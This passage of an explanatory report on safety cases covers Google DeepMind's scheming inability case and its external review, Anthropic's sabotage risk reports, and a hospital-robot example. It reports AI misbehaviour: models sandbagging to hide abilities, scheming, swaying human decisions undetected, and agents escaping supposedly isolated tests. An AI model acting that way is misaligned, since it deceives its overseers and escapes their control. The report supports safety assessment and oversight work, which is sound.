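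In one sketch of a safety case for a hypothetical model, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for extra training equal to about 10% of the original computation. If improvements exceed this margin, the developer has to write a new case. Staff can easily check the training limit, but the amount of training is only a rough guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed.

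Buhl and colleagues add that the developer may need to explain how it will prevent out-of-scope uses. A developer that excludes medical diagnosis, for instance, could test whether the model refuses to diagnose people.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their frameworks. The UK's AI Security Institute began researching safety cases in 2024, and its researchers have published sketches of several.

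### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, the one that the RobotCorp team later decided not to use as a component. It is an inability argument, which means that the model is safe because it isn't capable of causing the harm. In outline, the argument runs:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model (one with aims its developers did not intend) needs both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness, which is usable knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
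2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

The conclusion follows if the first two statements are true. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined both in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter authors' tendency to believe their own arguments. Google DeepMind clarified its top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the paper doesn't include a reply to the findings.

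The top claim in Google DeepMind's paper is that a given model, in a given deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". This wording could cover severe harm from any cause, including misuse by a user, although the rest of the paper is mostly about harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind chose the broad wording on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the claim about what the model can do depends on how well people supervise it.

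The table compares the case with the kinds of information that Buhl and colleagues recommended.

| What to state | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| System | Unclear whether the claim covers the language model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards |
| Deployment | "Internal deployment", which could mean Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| Changes and time limit | Covers "immediate successors" within four months, with no measurable test for when the case expires |
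| Assumptions | Oversight at least as strong as for human employees, with no details of who reviews what |
| Hazards left out | Unclear whether the case covers mistakes, or misuse combined with scheming |

The risk depends heavily on what "internal deployment" means. If everyone at Google can use the model, it might help write software for Android or Chrome, which each have billions of users. A reviewer who doesn't know whether such use is allowed can't judge how strong the evidence needs to be.

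Google DeepMind also left "severe harm" undefined, and said in another paper that society should decide which harms are severe. Barrett and colleagues replied that, until society agrees, the developer has to specify the scale of harm its case covers. They defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Without some definition, a developer could answer any counterexample by saying the harm wasn't severe enough.

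The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but the company's framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although many of the gaps matter less in a research paper, where readers can understand a new method without a list of departments. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing its tests and some objections to its own argument, and said the gaps reflected the state of the field.

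### Severe harm without exceptional stealth

The first step of the argument relies on a comparison with human employees. Google DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. Barrett and colleagues looked for counterexamples and found two clear ones.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more, although the estimate they cite has an upper figure of £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. In both accidents, the damage happened faster than people could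 stop it, so it did not depend on anyone hiding anything.

Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it doesn't count as severe harm under their definition. But if the estimate of CrowdStrike's damage is roughly right, the CrowdStrike accident alone refutes the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

Google DeepMind could fairly answer that these were accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to hide its intentions while it waited for an opportunity. But how much stealth the model needs depends on what it has permission to do, which Google DeepMind did not specify. A model that can send updates to millions of computers, for example, might need to hide only one bad change, which takes less skill than months of deception.

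The deployment could also supply the situational awareness that the model lacks. For example, an engineer might paste a description of the company's network into a prompt. The safety case would then depend entirely on the model's lack of stealth.

### Tests of a model without its tools

The reviewers drew their own diagram of the system, with 11 components, including the people who assign and review tasks, the model's memory, its tools, its access controls and the software that monitors it. Google DeepMind's tests mainly covered one component, the language model itself. Testing the sepsis model without the nurses who enter the readings and answer the alerts would leave a similar gap.

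Memory is one example of why the other components matter. A model might learn one harmless fact about the company's computers from each task. It could combine the facts from a hundred tasks if it can store notes, but not if it forgets everything between tasks. Most of Google DeepMind's tests of situational awareness involved a single session, so those tests could not detect this.

Nine of these 11 tests checked much the same thing, whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to complete a task. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Suppose that a model with situational awareness would fail any given test half the time. Its chance of failing every test would be about 1 in 2,000 with 11 independent tests, but 1 in 8 with three. A reader who treats the 11 failures as independent could therefore be far too confident that the model lacks situational awareness.

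Barrett and colleagues concluded that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model does badly on these particular tasks. They gave only weak support to the claim that it lacks the relevant abilities in deployment. The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion:

- Test results alone are not enough evidence. Google DeepMind did not rule out sandbagging, so a model might have the abilities and hide them.
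- Human oversight may be weaker than the case assumes. AI systems can produce more work than people can check, and in Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.
- Evidence about the model says little about the company. Staff might update the model without repeating the tests, or managers might reduce oversight to save money.

The reviewers recommended that Google DeepMind either limit the top claim to severe harm through scheming in a specified deployment, or add arguments about the other routes to harm. The narrower claim would fit the evidence better and make clear that someone else has to assess mistakes and misuse, which the current wording appears to cover.

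### Isolated tests that reached real systems

The April 2026 review describes a hypothetical accident in which a safety researcher tests an AI agent in a badly configured environment and the agent reaches real systems. The agent would need skill in cybersecurity and long-term planning. Stealth and situational awareness would help but not be necessary, so the accident could happen even if Google DeepMind was right that its model lacked them. The reviewers thought the scenario moderately plausible.

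In July 2026, agents in supposedly isolated tests reached real systems. In the best-known case, an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face. These incidents show that developers can't assume containment will hold. A safety case that assumes a model under test cannot affect the outside world leaves out whatever happens when the isolation fails. The incidents don't refute Google DeepMind's conclusion, because its safety case covered a different model and the harm was far from severe.

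Suppose a company runs 20,000 agent tests a year and misconfigures 1 in 1,000 of the test environments in a way that lets an agent escape. If agents escape from 1 in 10 of those 20 environments, there are two incidents a year. A more capable model might escape from half of them, which would mean ten incidents a year with no increase in staff mistakes. Years of safe tests with weaker models are therefore poor evidence that the same precautions will contain a stronger one.

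If the company checks every environment before the test starts and catches 95% of the errors, only one test a year gives the model a way out. Even the more capable model would then cause an incident about once every two years. The company could use records of these checks as evidence, along with its staff's attempts to break the isolation and proof that someone can stop a test quickly. Containment would then be a claim that reviewers could examine.

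### Hazards before release and below the threshold

A safety case that starts when a model is ready for release would not cover a breach during testing. Feakins and colleagues reviewed safety case research by people who work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue their developers' intended aims) and criticized most of it for concentrating on deployment. In their view, aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not merely because the aircraft did not crash in tests.

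Starting the safety case at release also excludes some of the best opportunities to reduce a hazard. A developer might remove material about weapons from the training data, but if nobody considers the hazard until training is over, the developer would have to train the model again. Buhl and colleagues did recommend building the case during development and updating it after release, though Feakins and colleagues consider their discussion brief.

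OpenAI's 2026 governance framework has a similar limit. OpenAI applies its risk assessment process to models it has deployed externally, and to internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. A model that causes harm in a test before any deployment might fall outside both categories.

Feakins and colleagues also question limiting safety cases to catastrophic harm. One influential paper they discuss sets the threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether goal misspecification, in which developers train a model towards the wrong goal, becomes a hazard only when it could cause harm on that scale. The same fault might lead one model to flatter a distressed user and a later, more capable model to do something far worse. A developer that leaves out the smaller harm could miss an early warning of the larger one.

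Their own example has the same limit. Its top goal is that the AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", and it covers only two hazards, deceptive alignment (in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They present it as a basic illustration, so the omissions are understandable, but a developer who copied it would leave out the smaller harms they want safety cases to consider.

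### What developers' risk reports cover

Anthropic publishes risk reports that serve much the same purpose as safety cases and state some of their limits more precisely than Google DeepMind did. It described the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations it might later have under its own policy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report.

Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic also applied this conclusion to future models within a stated scope, much as Buhl and colleagues recommend. It defined sabotage risk as misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* explains that Anthropic's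 report covered nine specific ways this could happen. The definition excludes misuse by people and sabotage that doesn't contribute to a catastrophe.

Anthropic later wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but said more analysis would help in some places.

Another Anthropic report, from February 2026, considered whether Opus 4.6 or a less capable model could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that the report's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

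Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI reduces 80 of those days to almost nothing. The project now takes about 20 days, so it is about five times faster, even though people still do a fifth of the original work. An argument that AI cannot do all of the research would not show that this acceleration is safe.

The February report also doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic limited its claims to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. This limit is sensible because tests of one model may be poor evidence about a stronger one. But by the time METR published its review in May, readers who wanted to know about the newer model needed a different document.

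The table compares the limits of these documents with those of Anthropic's August 2026 report and a study by METR.

| Document | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 in nine ways, and by future models within a stated scope | Misuse by people, and sabotage that doesn't contribute to a catastrophe |
| Anthropic's section on automated research, February 2026 | Opus 4.6 and less capable models | Claude Mythos Preview |
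| OpenAI's governance framework, May 2026 | Models deployed externally, and some risks from internal deployment | Other risks from internal deployment |
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | Events up to 15 July 2026 | Later events |
| METR's study of four companies, 2026 | Misalignment risks from AI agents used inside the companies between 16 February and 16 March | Use by customers, and anything after 16 March |

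Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the date for the August report and comments that a gap of about a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. If an incident in late July undermined one of Anthropic's assumptions, readers would not learn this from the August report.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, directly addressed internal use, which Google DeepMind's safety case left vague. It could not replace that safety case, however, because a study of one month doesn't show what a company's agents will be able to do six months later.

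### Narrow claims while methods are young

Some of these limits are reasonable. Buhl and colleagues point out that nobody can assess every way people might use a general-purpose model, and suggest that developers may have to write cases for specific applications instead of general release. Early cases could also cover only a few kinds of risk. Buhl and colleagues expect these cases to be somewhat experimental but want developers to write them anyway, because people will learn to write good ones mainly through practice.

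Google DeepMind's case supports this view. The case had many gaps, but outsiders could find them because the company had published a definite argument. If the company had waited until it could cover every risk, it might have published nothing, and reviewers could not have shown that the comparison with human employees was weak.

A company makes a mistake when it uses a narrow claim to justify a broad decision. A claim about scheming can't justify a release by itself, because the model customers buy can also make mistakes and help with misuse. Buhl and colleagues also warn decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust.

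A developer could instead limit the deployment to match the claim. It might give a new model to 200 engineers, prevent it from releasing software without human review, and write a case for that use alone. Managers would need a new case before giving the model to the other 184,800 employees of a company the size of Google, or to the public. This would delay useful products, and Buhl and colleagues note that developers and society benefit when a safety case can cover more uses. But managers would know which uses the evidence supported, and the 200 engineers could report problems that the tests had missed.

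## Recording, disclosing and reviewing what was left out

A manager who wants to extend a model's use from 200 engineers to the whole company has to know that the limit exists, why somebody set it and what would justify lifting it. Engineers who take over the hospital robot need to know the same things about its "dry floors only" limit. If the original engineers only wrote "out of scope" in the hazard log before moving to other jobs, their successors can't tell whether the exclusion was ever justified or still is.

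### What a usable record holds

A usable record lists the hazard, the reason for leaving it out, the evidence for that reason, the owner, the condition that would end the exclusion, and the next review date. "Out of scope" is not enough as a reason, because it only repeats the decision. Here is a complete entry for the robot, assuming the makers have fitted the moisture sensor and spoken to the head of cleaning.

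| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The robot skids on a wet floor and hits a person (hazard log, number 14) |
| Where the limit appears | "Dry indoor floors" in the top claim; the assumption that staff keep routes dry |
| Reason | At 1.5 metres per second, the robot cannot stop within 40 cm on wet vinyl |
| Evidence | Braking tests on dry vinyl; a calculated wet stopping distance of 57 cm; a two-week survey in which 0.5% of the distance was on wet floors |
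| Alternative rejected | A cap of 1.2 metres per second, because trips would take up to 25% longer |
| Enforcement | A moisture sensor that cuts the distance on wet floors by 90% |
| Remaining risk | About 0.05 injuries per million km |
| Owner | The head of cleaning, who can close corridors to the robot and accepted the hazard in writing on 2 November 2026 |
| Ends when | New tyres let the robot stop within 40 cm on wet vinyl |
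| Suspended if | Wheel-slip records put more than 0.1% of a month's distance on wet floors |
| Next review | 2 May 2027, or sooner if the owner, the flooring or the sensor changes |

The row about the rejected speed cap may be the most useful to a later reader, though it is easy to omit. A hospital that cares more about injuries than delivery times could read it and ask for the cap. The makers also need both conditions near the end of the table, because better tyres would make the exclusion unnecessary, and too much driving on wet floors would show that the sensor and the cleaners aren't enforcing it.

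### What official guidance asks for

British defence projects have to deal with assumptions before they write the safety case report. MOD wants people with direct knowledge of the subject to review and agree any assumption that the project can't replace with evidence. It suggests listing these assumptions in a separate document, the Master Data and Assumptions List, well before the report is due. The robot's makers could send such a list to the head of cleaning while they are still choosing tyres. If she replies that her staff mop the main corridor at noon, they can choose different tyres, whereas a week before delivery they could probably change only the wording of the safety case.

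MOD also warns that a caveat, or temporary limit on use, can create new hazards, and that several caveats can interact. A robot that stops at every puddle may block the corridor for a patient on a trolley. If another caveat confines the robot to one lift, and cleaners have just mopped the floor in front of that lift, the robot has no permitted route. MOD expects projects to plan how they will remove a caveat, with reviews and the normal approvals, so a sales manager couldn't remove the robot's dry-floor limit without them.

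The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), which predates the June 2026 guide, lists problems that inspectors have found in real safety cases. Authors sometimes make an unsupported assumption early on, for example that two safety systems are far enough apart for fire safety, and later treat it as fact. They also defer problems to an action plan with uncertain dates, or rely on outside services without identifying every claim they make about those services.

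Numbering each assumption and citing the number wherever the argument uses it would make the first of these problems easier to spot. The Office for Nuclear Regulation also expects authors to state potential weaknesses clearly, for instance in the summary, where a manager who reads nothing else will find them. When a safety case gets a new owner, the old and new owners should complete a formal handover in which the new owner accepts the responsibilities. In the robot example, a new head of cleaning would have to accept responsibility for the wet floors.

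Under the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, a team should define how and where people will use an aircraft before it develops the safety argument, and the intended operators should have enough influence over that definition. The team uses a checklist to consider night flying, ice, dust, low-level flight and many other conditions. Teams should also record any safety requirement they identified but left out of the formal requirements, and reviewers ask what the end user thinks of the omission.

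Once the aircraft is in service, reviewers ask whether its current or planned use differs from the intended use and, if so, who authorised the difference, whether it is temporary and how the operator will resolve it. A similar check on the robot might show that the hospital now sends it along a covered outdoor walkway to a new building, a route nobody considered when they wrote "indoor floors".

People don't always follow guidance. The Military Aviation Authority wrote its manual partly because its audits had found people poorly understood how to develop and use a robust safety case, especially when buying new aircraft.

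### Nimrod and the assumption of safety

The people who prepared the Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years. As the Military Aviation Authority explains, they thought they were documenting something they already knew. But the Nimrods were getting older and the RAF was using them more heavily, so the fleet's record was weaker evidence than it seemed. The safety case stated that a hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started, although crews routinely used it throughout the flight. It also relied on a fire detection and suppression system in a part of the aircraft that had neither. Anyone who believed these statements had little reason to analyse the risk of a mid-air fire there.

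The contractor's reports left 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, so anyone who read them could have seen the gaps. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the fatal hazard was among the 40%. The supposedly complete case was nevertheless handed over and signed off during a slide presentation "on a warm afternoon". Even a careful record of exclusions is useless if the people who approve the safety case don't read it.

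Haddon-Cave recommended in his 2009 review that safety cases become "Risk Cases", because they are about "managing risk, not assuming safety". MOD still called them safety cases in 2024. The new name might have helped a little, but the wording of the top claim matters more. Haddon-Cave agreed with two York academics, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that authors should argue that the risks are controlled, rather than that the system is safe, and show where more work is needed. To claim that a risk is controlled, such as the risk from wet floors, an author must at least name it.

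### Where exclusions get lost

Authors can disclose a limit but put it where few people will look. The robot's makers might do so in any of these places.

| Place | Example | How a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| A definition | "Floor" means a dry indoor floor | Replace each defined term with its definition |
| A footnote | "Wet surfaces not tested", below a table on page 74 | Read the notes to every test result |
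| A separate document | The user manual forbids use within 30 minutes of mopping | Ask for every document that limits use |
| A confidential annex | Anyone on the hospital network can send the robot commands | Ask for a list of the annex's subjects, then for access |
| A broad top claim | "The robot is acceptably safe", with tests only on dry floors | Compare the claim with the narrowest evidence beneath it |

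The last of these is the opposite of the exclusions in the robot's own safety case, where the claim is explicitly narrow. Here the claim covers wet floors but the argument doesn't, just as Google DeepMind's claim about severe harm was broader than its argument about scheming. Other limits are never written down. For example, the Opalinus Clay experts chose which scenarios to analyse, and the rejected ones were not named.

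Splitting a safety case across documents can hide an exclusion even when everyone is honest. Companies differ over which documents they count as part of the safety case, so the Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors to judge a case on all the available information. It also lists as a problem large cases in which reviewers approve many documents one at a time and everybody assumes the whole is sound once the last one is approved. An exclusion that depends on two documents can then go unnoticed if no reviewer reads both.

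Diagrams can have the same effect. Kelly gives the example of a GSN goal that all identified hazards "have been acceptably mitigated", with the hazard log as its evidence. If the log contains 15 entries closed as "out of scope", the goal is false, but readers can't tell unless they open the log.

### Bad drafting or bad faith

A misplaced limit doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide it. Engineers write under pressure, copy definitions from older documents and forget that readers don't share their knowledge. A reviewer who wants to judge intent needs evidence from outside the text, such as earlier drafts, the dates of test results and the engineers' answers to direct questions. If the word "dry" first appeared the week after a failed test on wet vinyl, the makers should explain why they added it.

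The direction of the errors also helps a reviewer judge whether they were careless. Suppose a reviewer finds ten ambiguous limits, and nine make the robot look safer. If each ambiguity were equally likely to help or hurt the makers, the chance of nine or more in their favour would be about 1%, so carelessness alone is a poor explanation. But wishful thinking would produce the same pattern without any deceit. The Office for Nuclear Regulation describes a "good news culture" in which authors play down difficulties, and expert judgement usually turns out to support the claim.

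Kelly describes how honest engineers get into this position. They start the safety case after finishing the design, then discover a problem that would cost too much to fix by redesigning the system. They can restrict how people use the system or write what he calls an "apologetic" safety case, which admits that something doesn't quite work as intended and argues that this is acceptable. Restricting use is the better choice if somebody enforces the restriction.

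Reviewers can usually demand a correction without deciding whether an omission was careless or dishonest. But the difference affects how far they trust the rest of the safety case. If the developers deliberately hid one failed test, reviewers should ask for the raw results of the others.

### Three ways to keep exclusions visible

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires a statement of applicability. The organisation compares its controls with a reference list in the standard, and gives reasons for those it includes and those it leaves out. If the robot's navigation uses AI, its makers would have to justify leaving out a control on, say, the quality of training data. Similarly, the Military Aviation Authority wants an aircraft's safety case to address the inclusion, or "justified exclusion", of technologies such as collision and terrain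 warnings.

A fixed list prevents silent omissions, because a missing row is obvious. But the statement lists controls, not hazards, so the makers could justify every row and never mention wet floors. They could also write "not applicable" 20 times, and the statement's value would then depend on how carefully the auditor checked it.

In Assurance 2.0, the stricter method built on CAE, authors look for defeaters, which are doubts about the argument. They record these, including the ones they have answered, so that later reviewers don't have to rediscover them. If they can't fully answer a defeater, they keep it as a residual doubt and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For the robot, "the sensor may miss a thin film of water" would stay in the case as a residual doubt, alongside the figure of 0.05 injuries per million kilometres. A narrow claim can still exclude an objection from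 the case, so reviewers should also record doubts about whether the claim is broad enough for the hospital's decision.

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, adds measurements from service called safety performance indicators. Each has a threshold and is tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may be false and somebody has to investigate. The 0.1% limit on wet-floor distance in the robot's record could serve as such a threshold.

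Counting wheel slips would reveal a problem sooner than counting injuries. Suppose the hospital has ten robots that each travel 5 km a day, or about 18,000 km a year together. At 0.05 injuries per million kilometres, they would injure someone on a wet floor about once in 1,100 years. Even if the true rate were 50 times higher, the hospital would probably see no injuries for a decade or more. Wheel slips happen often enough to show within a month that the robots are spending too long on wet floors.

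| Method | What it keeps visible | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of applicability | Controls that the organisation decided not to use | Hazards that match no control on the list |
| Recorded defeaters and residual doubts | Known objections to the argument | Objections that a narrow claim rules out |
| Safety performance indicators | Assumptions that fail in service | Assumptions that nobody measures, and rare events |

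There is little evidence that any of these methods prevents accidents, and no published study appears to compare accident rates with and without them. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor was satisfied with how a company manages AI, not that its products hurt fewer people. Worked examples of Assurance 2.0 show that engineers can use it, but not how many serious defeaters they would have missed without it.

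The best argument for indicators comes from cases where nobody compared an assumption with the record. The Nimrod safety case put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the fleet had about 30 such leaks in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006. If the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year, the estimate implied one leak a century, or two a year if it applied to each coupling separately and each aircraft had 200 couplings. A threshold of five leaks a year would have exposed the error before the aircraft was lost. This is hindsight, and exceeding the threshold would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

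Of the three, indicators are the most useful for an exclusion that depends on a measurable condition, such as a dry floor. They are of little use for an exclusion based on rarity, because with a cutoff of once in 10 million years there are no events to count. Recording doubt about the estimate is more realistic for those exclusions. After the 787 battery fires, the NTSB similarly wanted manufacturers to identify and justify their key assumptions.

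### How to review what a case leaves out

A reviewer can check the exclusions in five steps, and the order matters because each step uses the result of the one before.

1. Restate the top claim with all its conditions.
2. Match the exclusions to the hazard log.
3. Check that each owner has accepted the hazard.
4. Estimate the excluded risk.
5. Compare the result with the previous version.

Restating the claim means collecting every limit from the definitions, footnotes and manuals into one passage. The restated claim is that the robot is acceptably safe to deliver supplies on dry indoor floors, provided that nobody rides on it, porters load it below the mark, lift doors reopen for it, a nurse can reach the stop button in time, both brakes never fail together and no intruder takes over its software. A purchasing committee that would have accepted "acceptably safe" alone may want to discuss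 these conditions.

The reviewer then accounts for every entry in the hazard log. If the log has 60 hazards, and the argument addresses 41 and the restated claim excludes 15, then four are unaccounted for. She should also check that every exclusion matches a hazard in the log, because one that doesn't suggests that the log is incomplete.

A signature may not show that an owner has accepted a hazard. MOD distinguishes between agreeing a document, which confirms that it fairly represents the situation as far as the signatory knows, and authorising it, which includes accepting responsibility. The head of cleaning might sign to confirm that the floors are sometimes wet, without realising that she has accepted responsibility for the collisions. The reviewer should ask her what she thinks she agreed to do and whether she has the staff to do it.

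The reviewer estimates the excluded risk by adding up the figures in the records. Suppose the makers estimate 0.05 injuries per million kilometres from wet floors, 0.2 from people riding on the robot, 0.3 from overloading and 0.1 from lift doors. The total is 0.65, compared with 1 for everything the claim covers, so the hospital should expect about 65% more injuries than the headline figure. Nobody has a figure for the intruder, so the reviewer should write "not estimated" beside it, because a blank will look like zero to anyone who adds up the column.

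Comparing versions of a safety case shows how its claim has changed. If version 3 covered "indoor floors" and version 4 covers "dry indoor floors", the reviewer should find out what prompted the change. A new limit may reflect better knowledge, but removing a limit can be more worrying than adding one. If version 5 drops "dry", the makers need new evidence from wet floors, not just a note that the hospital found the restriction inconvenient.

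The reviewer needs independence as well as skill. The Military Aviation Authority lets each team choose its form of independent assurance, provided commercial, peer or rank pressure doesn't unduly influence the reviewer. Kelly warns that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but nobody who can criticise one. MOD expects people to keep trying to refute the safety argument throughout the system's life. If they find evidence that undermines the argument, the project should reassess the system's safety and may have to take the system out of service.

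### What disclosure costs

Some information about excluded hazards is worth keeping secret. A public note that anyone on the hospital network can command the robot would help an intruder more than a patient, and a competitor could learn a lot from an AI developer's list of tests that its safeguards failed. But companies can use the same argument to withhold anything embarrassing. For example, publishing the robot's stopping distance on wet vinyl would tell attackers nothing they couldn't easily measure themselves.

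Liability is a harder problem, because the makers' lawyers may fear that an injured visitor will use the exclusion record to prove that the company knew about the hazard, and they might advise the engineers to write less down. Writing less protects the company less than it seems to, because test results, emails and witnesses can also show what it knew, and without the record it can't show that it considered the hazard sensibly. Still, engineers will write more cautiously if they expect a lawyer to read every entry, and regulators will receive fewer candid records if they punish companies for them.

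The first drawback readers notice is length. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each of 300 exclusions, she needs 50 hours, and the five that could kill someone may get no more attention than the rest. Haddon-Cave complains of safety cases padded for their "thud factor". He cites Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash and thought a safety case need only identify the methods used and where to find the details. The makers could put the five largest exclusions in the summary and keep the full list in the hazard log.

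Confidential access can solve part of the secrecy problem. MOD's general rule is that other government departments, regulators and authorised representatives of the public should be able to inspect unclassified safety documents. A company with real secrets could publish the subject of each confidential exclusion, let an independent reviewer read the details, and publish the reviewer's conclusion. Outsiders would have to trust the reviewer, so they would need to know who paid her, what the company refused to show her, and whether she was free to publish a disagreement.

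Companies could also adopt MOD's rule for rejecting independent advice, which requires the person responsible for safety to justify in writing why a project isn't following it. If advisers keep raising the same point and the project keeps discounting it, someone more senior must endorse the decision. An AI developer could apply this rule, without publishing technical details, when a reviewer says that an exclusion is unjustified.

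Even with these arrangements in place, the people who work with the system still need to be told what was left out. The night nurse needs to know that the robot takes three times the distance to stop on a wet floor, and whom to call when she finds a puddle, but she doesn't need the braking calculations or the makers' correspondence with the head of cleaning.
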